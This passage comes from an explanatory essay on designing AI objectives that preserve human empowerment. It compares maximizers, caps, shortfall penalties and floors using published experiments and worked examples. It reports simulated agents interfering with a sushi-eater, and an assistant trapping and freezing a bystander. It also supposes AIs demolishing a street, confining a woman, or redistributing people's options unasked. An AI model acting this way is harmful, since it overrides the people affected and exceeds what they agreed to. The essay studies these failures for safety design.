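An experiment in a simulated kitchen compared an agent that considered the next user's abilities with one that imagined doing the next user's task itself. Both learned to close the fridge so that the remaining food didn't spoil. They acted differently when they had cooked with peanuts and the next user had an allergy. The agent that imagined itself in the kitchen only wiped it down, which took one step and left the next user unable to cook. The agent that considered the actual user took two steps to disinfect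 the kitchen. In another test, a tall agent that imagined itself as the next user put the salt on the top shelf, so a shorter user needed an extra step.

The kitchen agents received more reward the better they left things for others, so they had no reference level. For example, they preheated the oven for someone who was going to bake cookies. To limit the agent to avoiding harm, the researchers capped the extra reward:

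extra reward ∝ Σ P(V) · min(V(s), V(s_start))

Each V describes how well some possible later user could do from a given state, and P(V) is its probability. The cap means that leaving a user worse off than in the starting state lowers the reward, but leaving her better off doesn't raise it.

One example of the difference involved six agents that wanted to play with a doll, each entering the room from a different place. The first agent had to put the doll down somewhere when it finished. Without the cap, it left the doll close to most of the others. When its extra reward depended on whoever would be worst off, it left the doll where the longest walk was as short as possible. With the cap, it returned the doll to its original place, because leaving it anywhere else would have lengthened another agent's walk.

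In this set-up, only the first agent's actions change anything until it leaves, so the starting state is a safe reference. In a world that changes by itself, the sushi problem would return. The researchers leave other reference states to future work. They also gave the agent nearly complete knowledge of what the others would want to do, and warn that inaccurate knowledge could lead it to harm people.

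The cap allows harm that the agent makes up for. The 2021 version of *Be Considerate* notes that the best plan might be to cause some damage and then do just enough good to balance it. For example, a robot could use up the flour, which costs the next cook two extra steps, and leave the oven hot, which saves her two. Her overall prospects would be the same, even if she particularly wanted the flour. Counting her possible goals separately, as non-obstruction does, would catch this harm if one of those goals required the flour.

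The same version of the paper shows how much depends on the weight given to other people. Two agents shared a workshop with one key. Returning the key lost the first agent 1 point and saved the second 90, so the first agent returned it only if it gave the other's reward more than 1/90 of the weight it gave its own. Under any penalty of this kind, an AI will still cause harm if its task is valuable enough to outweigh the penalty.

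Counting people's options also requires considering what they know. If a robot moves a spare key to another drawer, the owner cannot use it until she finds out where it is. Klassen, Alizadeh Alamdari and McIlraith (2023), in *Epistemic Side Effects*, extended an existing method to avoid some harms of this kind, but they describe the general problem as unsolved.

### Human power as a floor

One approach is to set a floor, so that the AI pursues its task but may not let human power fall below the reference level, whatever it would gain elsewhere. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* mentions two such requirements, that long-term human power never fall below its initial value or that it never decrease. The paper does not develop the idea, and it warns that such a requirement might be infeasible.

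A natural disaster shows why. Suppose a woman lives beside a river that has a one in ten chance of flooding. If it stays dry, she will have 10 bits of power. If it floods, she will have 6 bits with the best help the AI can give, and 3 bits without it. The metric gives extra weight to bad outcomes. With its simplest settings, and leaving aside the present moment and any discounting, her long-term power before anyone knows whether the river will flood is

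−log₂(0.9 × 2⁻¹⁰ + 0.1 × 2⁻⁶) ≈ 8.7 bits

If the flood comes, she has at most 6 bits, so no plan can keep her at 8.7. The AI knew the exact chance of a flood and included it in the initial figure, so the shortfall doesn't come from a mistake in its model. Whenever luck affects people's power and the AI can't make up for bad luck, some outcomes will fall below the initial value.

A rule that her power must never decrease is even stricter. If the river stays dry this year, her power rises from 8.7 bits to 10, and 10 becomes the new minimum. Next year's flood risk may then make the rule impossible to satisfy even before any flood occurs.

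When every plan breaches the floor, the constraint forbids them all, so it gives the AI no reason to leave her with 6 bits rather than 3. A shortfall penalty does, because the shortfall is 2.7 bits with the AI's help and 5.7 without it. The AI could instead minimize the shortfall first and consider its task only after that. It would then help in the flood, but it would neglect its task for as long as it could reduce the shortfall even slightly.

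The designer could instead set the floor at the level that would have held without the AI, which the AI can always meet by doing nothing. In the flood, though, that floor drops to 3 bits, so the AI could continue its task without helping her.

Floors can also stop an AI from doing what people ask. The graduate with eight job offers, for example, has 3 bits of empowerment before she accepts one and 1 bit afterwards. If she asks an AI to send her acceptance letter, a floor at 3 bits forbids it. A rule that compares sending the letter with doing nothing at that step also forbids it, because she would still have all eight offers if the AI did nothing. Non-obstruction allows the AI to send the letter, because it compares how well she could pursue each goal from the time the AI is switched on, and she would not have asked if her goal had been to keep the offers open.

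## What do the two kinds of objective choose when they face the same plans?

An AI can compare people's power with a reference level and still behave exactly like a maximizer. Suppose a designer takes an AI that maximizes a person's empowerment, E(s), and tells it to maximize her gain over a fixed reference level, k, instead. For any two plans, leading to states s₁ and s₂,

(E(s₁) − k) − (E(s₂) − k) = E(s₁) − E(s₂)

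The difference between the plans' scores is the same as before, so the AI still picks the plan that gives her more empowerment. Soft maximization is unaffected too, because it depends only on differences between scores.

The reference doesn't have to stay constant for this to hold. If the reference is the world as it would have been had the AI never acted, it may change every day, but the AI can't affect it, so subtracting it lowers every plan's total by the same amount. A reference that assumes inaction only at the last step is a partial exception, because the AI's earlier actions do affect it. But in a world that changes only when the AI acts, doing nothing at step t leaves everything as it was at step t − 1, so the gain at each step is E(s_t) − E(s_{t−1}). If the AI doesn't discount later gains, they add up to E(s_T) − E(s_0) over T steps, so the AI again has a reason to make the final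 score as high as it can.

To change the AI's choice, the designer has to cap the gains, penalize departures or turn the reference into a floor. Capping gains and penalizing shortfalls come to the same thing. If v is the value of an option and v_ref is its value in the reference state,

min(v, v_ref) = v_ref − max(v_ref − v, 0)

The left side is a reward capped at the reference. The right side is a fixed number minus a shortfall penalty, and the fixed number doesn't affect the choice. The cap that Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues tested therefore leads to the same choices as a shortfall penalty.

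### Four plans and seven rules

The following example is an illustration and does not come from any of the papers. A woman runs a shop that her parents opened. She can reach four futures with certainty: she can carry on with the shop (a), turn it into a café (b), retrain as a nurse (c) or move to the coast (d). That gives her 2 bits of empowerment, and this is the reference state. An AI can follow one of four plans:

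- *Idle* leaves her with a, b, c and d.
- *Extend* keeps all four and adds e, f, g and h, which makes 8 futures, or 3 bits.
- *Swap* takes away a and adds e, a job managing a supermarket, so she still has 2 bits.
- *Rebuild* demolishes her street, which removes a and b, and adds 62 new futures. She has 64 in all, or 6 bits.

The table shows each plan's score under seven rules. Lower penalties are better. The option-by-option penalties count the futures she loses, and the change penalty also counts the ones she gains.

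| Rule | Idle | Extend | Swap | Rebuild | The AI's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximize the total | 2 | 3 | 2 | 6 | Rebuild |
| Maximize the gain over the reference | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 | Rebuild |
| Shortfall penalty on the total | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Any of the four |
| Change penalty on the total | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 | Idle or Swap |
| Shortfall penalty, option by option | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | Idle or Extend |
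| Change penalty, option by option | 0 | 4 | 2 | 64 | Idle |
| Maximize the total above an option-by-option floor | 2 | 3 | Breaches the floor | Breaches the floor | Extend |

All four rules that depend only on the total can take the shop away from her. This includes the two relative rules, because a new future offsets a lost one in the total. The three option-by-option rules never take the shop away.

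Swap scores better than Extend under both change penalties, so an AI that had to choose between the two plans would take away her shop rather than give her four new possibilities. This is a serious drawback for a penalty whose main attraction was that it protected the off switch.

### What a cap changes in practice

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) comes closest to directly testing the two kinds of objective. Its agent has one task and may afterwards get a second in the same world, which is to reach a randomly drawn state. The agent earns an extra reward for being ready for that second task. In the version without a reference, the extra reward is the average reachability of all possible states, which is an absolute objective, although it measures the AI's options and not a person's. In the other version, the extra reward for each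 state is capped at what an agent that had done nothing since the start could earn.

In the sushi restaurant experiment, the agent can't reach any state that includes the sushi once the hungry person has eaten it. The uncapped agent therefore took the sushi away in every episode, while the capped agent left it alone. In two other worlds, both agents avoided breaking a vase and pushing a box into a corner, so the cap did no harm there. When the rewards were estimated by a neural network rather than calculated exactly, the uncapped agent interfered with the sushi 0.64 times per episode and the capped agent 0.05 times.

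A smaller example in the same paper shows how strong the incentive is. A world has two states and will move permanently from the first to the second unless the agent prevents it. If the agent keeps the world in the first state, the agent can still reach either state later. With γ at 0.99, the uncapped agent prevents the change unless the second state is at least 100 times as likely as the first to be its next goal.

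Krakovna and colleagues also prove that, in a world without randomness, no plan earns more of the capped reward than doing nothing. The capped reward therefore gives the AI no reason to interfere, but it also gives it no reason to help. In the four-plan example, a shortfall penalty leaves Idle and Extend tied. The problem is worse for someone who starts with very little. A woman locked in a cell with only one possible future has 0 bits, so by this measure she can't fall lower, and an AI that only avoids shortfalls can leave her there without penalty. The absolute objective gives the AI a reason to open the door, which is a powerful argument for it.

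A shortfall penalty therefore needs a second aim, which in most of the research is a task. The result depends on how the designer weighs the two. If a construction task gives 10 points for Rebuild and nothing for the other plans, and each lost future subtracts 3 points, Rebuild still comes out 4 points ahead. In their 2020 experiments, Krakovna and colleagues used the largest penalty weight at which the agent still completed its task. A designer can find this weight without knowing in advance what counts as harm. But choosing the weight this way also guarantees that the AI will do the task, even if the only way is to demolish the street.

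### Why a total lets new options replace old ones

The loss of the shop under Swap isn't a quirk of the empowerment formula. Economists who study freedom of choice reached a more general result with a simpler measure. In 1990, Pattanaik and Xu, in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, proposed three conditions for judging which of two sets of options offers more freedom:

1. All sets with a single option offer the same freedom, since none of them offers a choice.
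2. Two options offer more freedom than either one alone.
3. Adding the same new option to two sets, or removing the same option from both, doesn't change which set offers more.

They proved that the only ranking that meets all three conditions is by number of options, with more options ranked higher. They called this principle naive, although each condition looks reasonable by itself.

By the first condition, a set containing only the shop offers the same freedom as a set containing only the supermarket job. Adding b, c and d to both sets gives Idle and Swap, which offer equal freedom by the third condition. Replacing b with another new future in the same way gives a set of four that still offers the same freedom as Idle. Rebuild contains that set and 60 further futures, so it offers more freedom than Idle.

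Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, weakened the second condition so that an extra option may leave freedom unchanged but can't reduce it, and dropped the part of the third about removing options. The only rankings that still met the conditions were counts that stop at some number. If the count stops at four, for example, a fifth option adds nothing, and all four of the AI's plans tie. This matches the result for the shortfall penalty on the total. A cap alone therefore doesn't protect the shop. To protect it, the designer has to give up the first condition and let the ranking depend on which options a person has.

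The human power metric also ignores which goals a person can attain. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* includes an axiom, called neutrality, that requires a person's power to depend only on how many goals she can attain and how reliably. When every future is certain, as it is here, the metric gives the four plans the same scores as empowerment does.

Comparing sets option by option avoids replacement, but it leaves many pairs of sets unranked. One set clearly offers more than another only if it contains everything in the other. Extend beats both Idle and Swap on this test, but the test can't rank Idle against Swap, or Rebuild against any of the other three. Foster calls this approach severely incomplete and counting profoundly arbitrary, and he concludes that there is strong reason to consider which options are desirable.

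### Maximizing above a floor

The last rule in the table seems to combine the best of both approaches:

maximize E(s), subject to R(s; x) ≥ R(reference; x) for every future x

Under R (reachability), the AI has to leave every existing future at least as attainable as it was, and beyond that it gives the person as much as it can. Of the four plans, it chooses Extend, probably the one most people would want. It would also open the locked cell.

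The floor becomes a problem when the world contains more than four futures. Heating the shop closes every future in which that fuel is still in the tank, and ordering flour closes every future in which the supplier sold it to someone else. Suppose an action has a 1% chance of closing any particular future, independently of the others. With 4 futures, the action has a 96% chance of closing none of them. With 100, the chance is 37%, and with 1,000 it is about 0.004%. In a detailed description of the world, the floor would rule out almost everything except doing nothing.

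The AI also can't check every future. Krakovna and colleagues' exact method ran out of memory in their largest simulated world, and even in the smaller ones they estimated the reward from a sample of 10 possible goals. Sampling can work for a penalty, because the agent averages over many samples as it learns, but it works badly for a floor that the AI checks once before it acts. If a plan closes 5 futures out of 1,000, a random sample of 10 misses all of them 95% of the time.

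The choice of reference state can make the floor even stricter. In another of Krakovna and colleagues' examples, an agent has to open a door to go to the store, and the wind will knock over a vase if the door stays open. An agent that compares each action with inaction at the last step predicts that the vase would break if it opened the door and then did nothing. A floor based on this comparison would forbid the agent to leave the house, even though it could shut the door behind it. The same comparison is too lenient when used as a penalty. The agent is penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door, and closing the door doesn't reduce the penalty, so it leaves the door open. For this reason, the 2020 paper recommends inaction from the start as the reference. The researchers had moved away from that reference a year earlier because it led an agent to rescue a vase and then break it.

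To make the floor usable, a designer can protect fewer futures or give some of them more weight. Krakovna and colleagues suggested both in their earlier paper. The AI could track a set of representative states and learn from human feedback how much each one matters. The choice of states then determines what the AI may destroy. If the set includes "she runs her parents' shop", the floor rules out Swap, but if it includes only "she runs a shop", a supermarket might satisfy that entry. Neither wording is more accurate, so the designer has to decide whether one shop can stand in for another. Measuring options was supposed to avoid this kind of value judgement.

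Foster describes a less arbitrary way to shorten the list, which economists call effective freedom. One set of options offers at least as much freedom as another if its best option is at least as good as the other's under every preference the person might turn out to have. Swap fails if the woman might want the shop above everything else, but passes if every preference she might have ranks the supermarket job at least as high as the shop. This test has the same form as Turner's non-obstruction condition and the same weakness, because someone must say which preferences are possible. If all preferences are possible, the test is as strict as comparing the sets option by option, and if only one is possible, the test compares only the best option in each set.

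An appendix to *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* sketches a combined design that avoids listing protected futures by putting the floor under the total. The AI works out what its current user wants and helps with that, but it may take an action only if

expected value of −2^(−L(s′)) ≥ −2^(−P(s)) / (1 − γ)

where P is people's combined power at present and L is their long-term power after the action. The right side is the score they would get if their power stayed at its present level for ever. The formula is shown here with the paper's parameter for inequality over time set to 1.

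This floor rules out a permanent drop from 2 bits to 1, but it permits all four of the plans for the woman with the shop, including Rebuild. It also permits temporary losses. With the simplest parameter values and γ at 0.99, a plan could leave her with no choice for 27 steps and still pass, provided she had 6 bits for ever afterwards. If a step were a day, the AI could confine her to the house for almost a month while it rebuilt the street, without having to ask whether she would agree.

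### Is an existing option worth more than a new one?

An advocate of maximization can reasonably ask why the shop deserves protection. If a and e are equally good, replacing one with the other loses nothing, and gaining 62 new futures seems to more than make up for losing two old ones. The philosopher G. A. Cohen (2011) gives the best-known answer in *Rescuing conservatism*. He defends a bias in favour of keeping what is valuable, even when something more valuable could replace it. A person may value a thing as the particular thing it is, or because of her relation to it, and not only for how much value it contains. The woman may care about her parents' shop in both ways, and a better shop across the road would not matter to her in either way.

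Philosophers disagree about whether this is a distinct kind of reason. Sass (2021), in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, argues that someone who judges actions only by their results can explain many of Cohen's cases by counting historical significance as valuable in itself. *Conservatism Reconsidered* (2022) argues that the usual cases don't favour Cohen over standard theories of value, but constructs another that does, for people who share his attitude. Those who take the intuition seriously haven't settled what justifies it. Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, distinguishes three versions of conservatism and finds problems with two of them.

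Sass's proposal would let a maximizer value the shop's history, but the shop would need extra weight, not just a longer description. "She runs the shop that her parents opened in 1970" is still a single future, and it counts no more than any of the 62 new ones. If every other future counts once, the shop has to count more than 61 times for Idle to beat Rebuild. With a weight just above 61, the AI would still give up the shop if it found a plan with 600 new futures. A floor would rule out giving up the shop, however many new futures a plan offered.

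However, Cohen's argument supports a floor only under options that have value, and many existing options have none. A town that eradicates a disease removes the possibility of anyone there catching it. A floor that protected that possibility as it protects the shop would forbid the eradication, so the relative objective also has to distinguish good options from bad ones.

### Does an absolute objective avoid choosing a reference?

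Choosing a reference state is difficult, and an absolute objective doesn't entirely avoid that difficulty, even though its formula doesn't contain one. The designer still has to choose which variables count, how far ahead to look and how to model the person, and those choices are usually based on the world as it is now.

Changing the AI's model of the person can be enough to change its choice. Suppose the woman is certain to succeed at her existing futures, but the model gives her only a 10% chance at each of the 62 new ones because nobody like her has tried them. With its reliability parameter set to 2, the human power metric gives Rebuild log₂(2 + 62 × 0.01), or about 1.4 bits. That is less than the 2 bits she has now, so the AI leaves her street alone. If the model instead assumes that she would learn, and gives her a 90% chance at each, Rebuild scores about 5.7 bits and the AI demolishes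 the street. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* suggests a model of human behaviour that includes people's habits and social norms, with their reliability estimated from observation. Unless the model also predicts how people would adapt, the AI would count only what they can do today.

The horizon has a similar effect. Suppose Rebuild takes five years, during which she has only futures c and d (1 bit), while Extend works immediately. If the AI adds up her empowerment year by year, Extend has the higher total for any horizon up to eight years, and Rebuild does from nine years on. The definition of empowerment doesn't specify which horizon to use.

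The list of possible goals also reflects the present. The paper hopes to derive it from what language models have learned about human goals in general. Those models learn from what people have already written, so the list will probably leave out goals that nobody has thought of yet. Counting all futures equally still involves an assumption about what people want. Foster describes a method, which he credits to Kenneth Arrow, of giving each possible preference a probability and averaging over them. He notes that this can reduce to simple counting when every conceivable preference is equally likely. A plain count therefore gives the same answer as assuming that people are as likely to want any one thing as any other.

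Defenders of the absolute objective can reasonably reply that a relative objective also needs a list of variables, a horizon and a model of the person, plus a reference state. Nor does a present-day list make an AI favour the present. If the 62 new futures are on the list and the woman can attain them, the maximizer still demolishes the street. The hidden choices show that the maximizer's designer has made judgements about people's lives, but not that the AI works like a floor in practice.

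The case for the floor depends more on how little the AI has to know. To reject Rebuild, it only needs to predict that the shop and the café will be gone. It doesn't have to estimate how good the 62 new futures would be, or whether they would exist. A maximizer has to get those estimates right, and it has the least evidence about the plans that change the most. If none of the new futures appeared, Rebuild would leave her with two of her original four, while Extend would leave her with all four, although she could have lost anything the designer left off the list.

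## What happens when one person's empowerment comes at another's expense?

Demolishing the woman's street would affect everyone who lives on it, but the rules compared so far counted only her options. People share space, resources and authority, so an assistant that widens one person's options can narrow another's. A robot that clears its owner's hallway may pile the boxes against a neighbour's door. Money spent on one patient's treatment can't also be spent on another's. If one of two business partners gains the right to overrule the other, the second partner loses a veto.

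Most experiments on empowering assistants involved only one person, so nobody else could lose out. *When Empowerment Disempowers* (Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) added a second person. The assistant serves a *user*, while a *bystander* with her own goals moves around in the same space, as is usually the case in homes and hospitals. The paper quotes Henry Evans, a quadriplegic man who uses and studies assistive robots, as saying that people won't regularly use a device that helps a patient unless it also makes the caregiver's life much easier.

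### An assistant that shut someone in

The experiments took place on small simulated grids. The user and the bystander each earned a reward for reaching a goal square, and on some grids they had to fetch a key first. Neither one's reward affected the other's, and both could stand on the same goal square at once, so they weren't competing. Each followed a fixed program that took the shortest route. They couldn't move the boxes on the grid or walk through each other. The assistant could move boxes but didn't know anyone's goal. It learned by trial and error to maximize a score for the user's options.

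Yang and colleagues tried four such scores: an estimate of effective empowerment, the variance measure from Du and colleagues, and two of the measures of choice from Franzmeyer and colleagues. The empowerment estimate assumed that people move at random, because the assistant didn't know how they would behave.

On one grid, the assistant pushed a box across the end of a hallway, trapping the bystander. This increased the user's options, but the user would have gained just as much if the assistant had stepped aside without touching the box. The score didn't include the bystander, so the assistant had no reason to pull the box back.

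Changing what the assistant could do didn't remove the problem. An assistant that could push boxes but not pull them helped the user less and harmed the bystander about as much. One with no body, which could move any box on the grid, also disempowered the bystander. One that could freeze the bystander for four steps did so more and more often as training went on. In all four settings, the bystander was worse off under all four scores.

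The researchers then made 110 versions of the hallway grid by moving the keys and goals. The assistant that maximized the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. In the other four, the goal was in the hallway and the assistant couldn't push the box into it. The harm persisted when the two people had different goals, so the narrow hallway caused it, not a conflict over what they wanted.

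In a 2026 revision of the study, Yang and colleagues found the effect in 27% to 96% of generated environments, depending on the assistant's objective and abilities. Their procedure for generating layouts surrounds the user with boxes and keeps the remaining boxes off the bystander's shortest route, so the user starts with a lot to gain and the bystander with a lot to lose. The percentages show that the problem is common in such layouts, but they aren't estimates of how often it would occur in real homes.

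### Disempowered compared with what?

The assistant in these experiments had an absolute objective, but the researchers judged it by a relative measure. They define disempowerment as

D = J(reference assistant) − J(trained assistant)

where J is the bystander's expected empowerment, added up over time, when she shares the space with that assistant. If D is above zero, the trained assistant has disempowered her. The reference in the experiments was an assistant that acted at random.

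The revised study also includes a theorem about when this happens. It concerns trade-offs, which are actions that raise the user's empowerment and lower the bystander's. For example, if the trained assistant makes three more trade-offs than the reference assistant would, and each lowers the bystander's empowerment by at least half a bit, she loses at least 1.5 bits from them. If everything else the trained assistant does differently gives her back at most 1 bit, she ends up at least 0.5 bits worse off.

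This is mostly a way to classify actions. It doesn't predict when an assistant will learn to make trade-offs, but it helps a designer find where they could occur. The paper shows that closing a bottleneck, such as the hallway, is a trade-off whenever it reduces the bystander's empowerment and increases the user's.

D depends on the reference. Suppose the bystander would have 3 bits of empowerment if the assistant did nothing. A random assistant sometimes blocks her way by accident, which leaves her with 2 bits on average, and the trained assistant leaves her with 1.5. She has lost half a bit compared with the random assistant but 1.5 bits compared with inaction. If the trained assistant left her with 2.5 bits, she would still have lost half a bit compared with inaction, but she would not count as disempowered compared with the random assistant.

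The error can also go the other way. Suppose the bystander starts out trapped in a corner. A random assistant would occasionally free her by luck, but a trained assistant that attends only to the user might never go near her. The trained assistant has disempowered her through neglect if the reference is a random assistant, but has done her no harm if the reference is inaction. Choosing a reference policy can't settle whether neglect should count, because that depends on what an assistant owes to people it doesn't work for.

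The clearest examples in the study don't depend on this choice. An idle assistant never pushes a box across a hallway or freezes anyone, so the bystander would also lose empowerment compared with inaction. In the freezing experiment, the random assistant could also freeze her by chance, so the comparison probably understated the harm. The percentages for the generated layouts are less secure, because a different reference could change the sign of the result for many layouts.

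### Counting the bystander too

The obvious remedy is to have the assistant maximize the sum of both people's empowerment. This worked well for the bystander, although Yang and colleagues had expected it to fall short. They tested it on the 106 layouts where the assistant had disempowered her. Her empowerment rose in 52% of them and didn't change significantly in the rest.

As a result, the user earned significantly less reward than with an assistant that served only the user. The researchers suggest that such an assistant might be better aligned with society's values, but they leave open whose interests it should serve. They also doubt that the method would work with many bystanders, because the assistant has to know what each one can do.

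Another weakness of summing empowerment is that a large gain to one person can outweigh any loss to another. If the user and the bystander each have 1 bit of empowerment, a plan that raises the user to 4 bits and leaves the bystander with none increases the total from 2 bits to 4.

*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* combines people's power in a way that limits such exchanges:

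P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI)

I is one person's power in bits, measured by the goals she could attain, and the sum runs over everyone. The parameter ξ (xi) is above 0 and sets how strongly the AI favours the people with the least power. Someone who can choose freely among N goals adds 1/N^ξ to the sum, so people with fewer options add more, and the AI tries to make the sum small. With ξ = 1, two people with 1 bit each give ½ + ½ = 1, so P is 0. The plan that leaves one of them with 4 bits and the other with none gives 1/16 + 1, which lowers P to about −0.09, so the AI prefers to leave both with 1 bit.

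The formula follows from conditions on how an AI should rank distributions of power:

- Only the amounts of power matter, not who has them.
- Giving anyone more power is an improvement if nobody else's changes.
- People who have the same power under two plans don't affect the choice between them.
- Adding an all-powerful person to the population changes nothing, because the concern is with people who lack power.
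- Discounting everyone's chances of success by the same factor, which subtracts the same number of bits from each person, doesn't change the ranking.
- Moving power from a more powerful person to a less powerful one is an improvement, provided the two don't change places.

The third condition means the AI can score each person separately and add up the scores. The condition about discounting leaves only three kinds of score: one that grows exponentially with a person's bits, the bits themselves, or −2^(−ξI). The joint assistant in the grid experiments added up the bits themselves. The last condition rules out everything except −2^(−ξI). The logarithm in P comes from a separate requirement, that one person's power in unrelated parts of life should add up.

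### How far the formula protects a person's last choice

With ξ = 2, four people with 1 bit each add ¼ apiece to the sum, for a total of 1. If an AI reduces one of them to 0 bits, leaving her no choice, she alone adds 1. The other three still add something, so the sum rises above 1 and P falls, however much power they gain.

In general, the protection holds against gains to k other people with 1 bit each if

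k ≤ 2^ξ − 1

The number of other people is one for ξ = 1, three for ξ = 2 and seven for ξ = 3. Heitzig and Potham set ξ to 1 in their 2025 version so that an AI would not take one person's last yes-or-no choice to benefit one other person.

With four others and ξ still at 2, the guarantee no longer holds. The sum starts at 5/4, and the AI will take the woman's last choice if doing so raises each of the four from two options (1 bit) to more than four (above 2 bits). With 1,000 others, a gain of about 0.002 bits each is enough. Protecting her against any gain to 1,000 such people would require a ξ of about 10, and against any gain to 8 billion, about 33.

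She is much safer if the others are already powerful, because giving more options to people who already have many adds little to P. If they have 10 bits each and ξ is 2, no gain to 786,000 of them, however large, could justify taking her last choice.

Trades between people who both have many options are easier to justify. Heitzig and Potham calculate that, with ξ = 1, an AI can take one of a person's many options if it gives two more to someone equally powerful, or five more to someone with twice as many options. The formula strongly protects people who have almost no options, but it lets the AI take options from everyone else if others gain enough.

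### A floor for each person

A designer could instead set a floor for each person, so that the AI may not leave anyone with less power than they have in a reference state, no matter how many other people would benefit.

To see how the rules differ, suppose a user has 1 bit of empowerment and a bystander has 3. The assistant can stay idle, step out of the user's way, give the user part of a workshop that the bystander now has to herself, or block the hallway. In the last column, each person's floor is the empowerment they have if the assistant stays idle.

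| Plan | User's bits | Bystander's bits | Sum | P (ξ = 2) | Both floors met? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay idle | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1.91 | Yes |
| Step aside | 2 | 3 | 5 | 3.68 | Yes |
| Divide the workshop | 4 | 2 | 6 | 3.91 | No |
| Block the hallway | 6 | 1 | 7 | 2.00 | No |

An assistant blocks the hallway if it maximizes either the user's empowerment or the sum. It divides the workshop if it maximizes P. It steps aside if it does the most it can for the user without breaching a floor.

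Dividing the workshop halves the bystander's options and gives the user eight times as many as before, which many people would call fair. But the assistant would do it without asking her or considering who paid for the workshop. Under the first condition, it wouldn't even matter if the two people swapped levels of empowerment. If the user had 3 bits and the bystander 1, P would be the same as when the assistant was idle, although the bystander would have lost three-quarters of her options.

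P also doesn't depend on whether the same person keeps losing. Suppose that on any given day one of two people has 3 bits and the other has none. P is the same whether they take turns or one of them has nothing every day. An appendix to *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* describes an alternative that combines each person's power over her lifetime before comparing people. With ξ above 1 and the other parameters at their simplest values, an AI using this alternative would prefer that they take turns. The paper compares people first largely for practical reasons, such as having a figure for humanity's power at any given moment.

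### Redistribution that nobody asked for

Strong aversion to inequality can justify taking many options from one person to give another a few. Suppose a shipowner has 1,024 options and a deckhand has 4. With ξ = 2, an AI would cut the shipowner to 5 options if that were how to raise the deckhand from 4 to 8, because P would rise from 4.00 to 4.17. The deckhand might have no use for the extra four, and the AI could maximize P without checking.

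Both papers list redistribution among the possible effects of their objective, but argue that it may not be undesirable because it happens only when it increases aggregate power. This assumes that P is the right way to add up power, which someone who objects to the transfer would deny. *A Fair Objective* also concedes that its conditions may seem extreme, and defends them by appeal to minimal individual rights, the idea that each person should keep some choices whatever others might gain. That is a good reason to protect the deckhand's last options, but a weaker one for taking 1,019 from the shipowner, who presumably has rights too.

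The case for the formula is stronger when the AI is handing out something that nobody owns yet. If it has money to divide between two people, and each person's power rises in proportion to her share, it divides the money equally. The 2026 paper shows that it divides things unequally only when one concentrated share is worth far more than two small ones. For example, if a medicine works only as a full dose and there is one dose for two patients, the AI gives it all to one of them. Floors would offer no guidance in either case, because no division of the money or medicine leaves anyone with less than before.

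### When floors conflict

Floors set at what each person would have had without the AI can't conflict, since the AI can meet them all by doing nothing. But they also protect whatever power people already hold over one another. Suppose a man controls the only bridge out of a village of 100 people and decides each morning who may cross. That gives him 100 separate yes-or-no choices, or 100 bits of power. If the AI opened the bridge to everyone, each villager would gain 1 bit and he would lose all 100, so the sum wouldn't change. An AI that maximized P would open the bridge, but one that had to meet his floor could do so only if it gave him 100 bits of power elsewhere.

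A designer could exclude power over other people from the floor, but that power isn't always easy to separate from a person's power over her own life. For example, a parent's authority over a small child is both. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* leaves the study of people's power over each other's power to future work.

Floors set at the starting level can conflict. For example, two farmers share a well and have 4 bits of empowerment each. The well runs low, and the AI can either leave both with 3 bits or leave one with 4 and the other with 2. The total shortfall is 2 bits either way, so the AI needs a rule for weighing the farmers' losses against each other. P would rank the equal split higher. Individual floors therefore don't remove the need to compare people, though they can limit it to cases where somebody has to lose.

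Strict floors are also hard to satisfy when many people are affected. A delivery robot crossing a pavement briefly gets in someone's way, and a floor for 1,000 people is unworkable for the same arithmetic reason as a floor for 1,000 futures. A designer could instead set a lower, fixed floor, such as 2 bits for everyone. In the workshop example, this would allow the assistant to step aside or divide the workshop, but not to block the hallway. It would also forbid the assistant from staying idle, because the user starts with only 1 bit. A fixed floor can therefore require an AI to help people, while a floor based on inaction never does.

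Someone also has to check that each person keeps the minimum level of empowerment. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues propose a way to monitor how much power a system's users retain. It compares how often people attain the goal they are pursuing with how often they would attain it by chance, and both rates can come from logs of their interactions with the system. The gap gives a lower bound on how much people's goals still shape what happens. The method covers one person at a time and depends on a record of what that person did. A bystander who never uses the system may leave no such record, so the method could miss her loss of power if the system's robot shuts her in a hallway.

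## What reference level could serve a whole society as it changes?

An AI system that serves a society for decades will outlast the conditions in which its designers chose the reference level. People will invent things, change their laws, die and have children, so a minimum that was generous in 2030 may be trivial by 2060.

Suppose that people in a town have 8 bits of power each in 2030 and 12 bits in 2060. The designer could fix the minimum at its 2030 value, reset it each year to the previous year's value, or let it rise with every gain and never fall. The designer could also choose a level, such as 9 bits, without referring to any earlier state. A minimum that allowed no loss would rule out most actions, so suppose that the resetting rule allows a loss of 1% a year. The table shows what each rule would let an AI do from 2060 onwards. In the last column, the townspeople ask the AI to close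 their airport, which would reduce each person's power by half a bit. All the numbers are invented.

| How the designer sets the minimum | Minimum for 2061 | Cut everyone to 9 bits at once | Take 1% every year | Close the airport on request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed in 2030 | 8 bits | Allowed | Allowed for 40 years | Allowed |
| Reset each year, with 1% tolerance | 11.88 bits | Forbidden | Allowed for ever | Forbidden |
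| Rises but never falls | 12 bits | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Set directly | 9 bits | Allowed | Allowed for 28 years | Allowed |

### Fixed, resetting and rising levels

A level fixed at one date doesn't protect anything that people gain later. In the table, the AI could take everyone from 12 bits back to 8, which removes 15 of every 16 options, without penalty. If someone had fixed the level in Britain in 1850, an AI that upheld it today could take away antibiotics and women's right to vote. People born after the date also have no level of their own. The designer could give each child the level their parents had, but then the children of poor parents would have less protection.

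The reference level could be the empowerment people would have if the AI had never acted, which would change as society changes. But by 2060, an AI that began acting in 2030 would have to simulate 30 years of history that never happened, in which different children would have been born.

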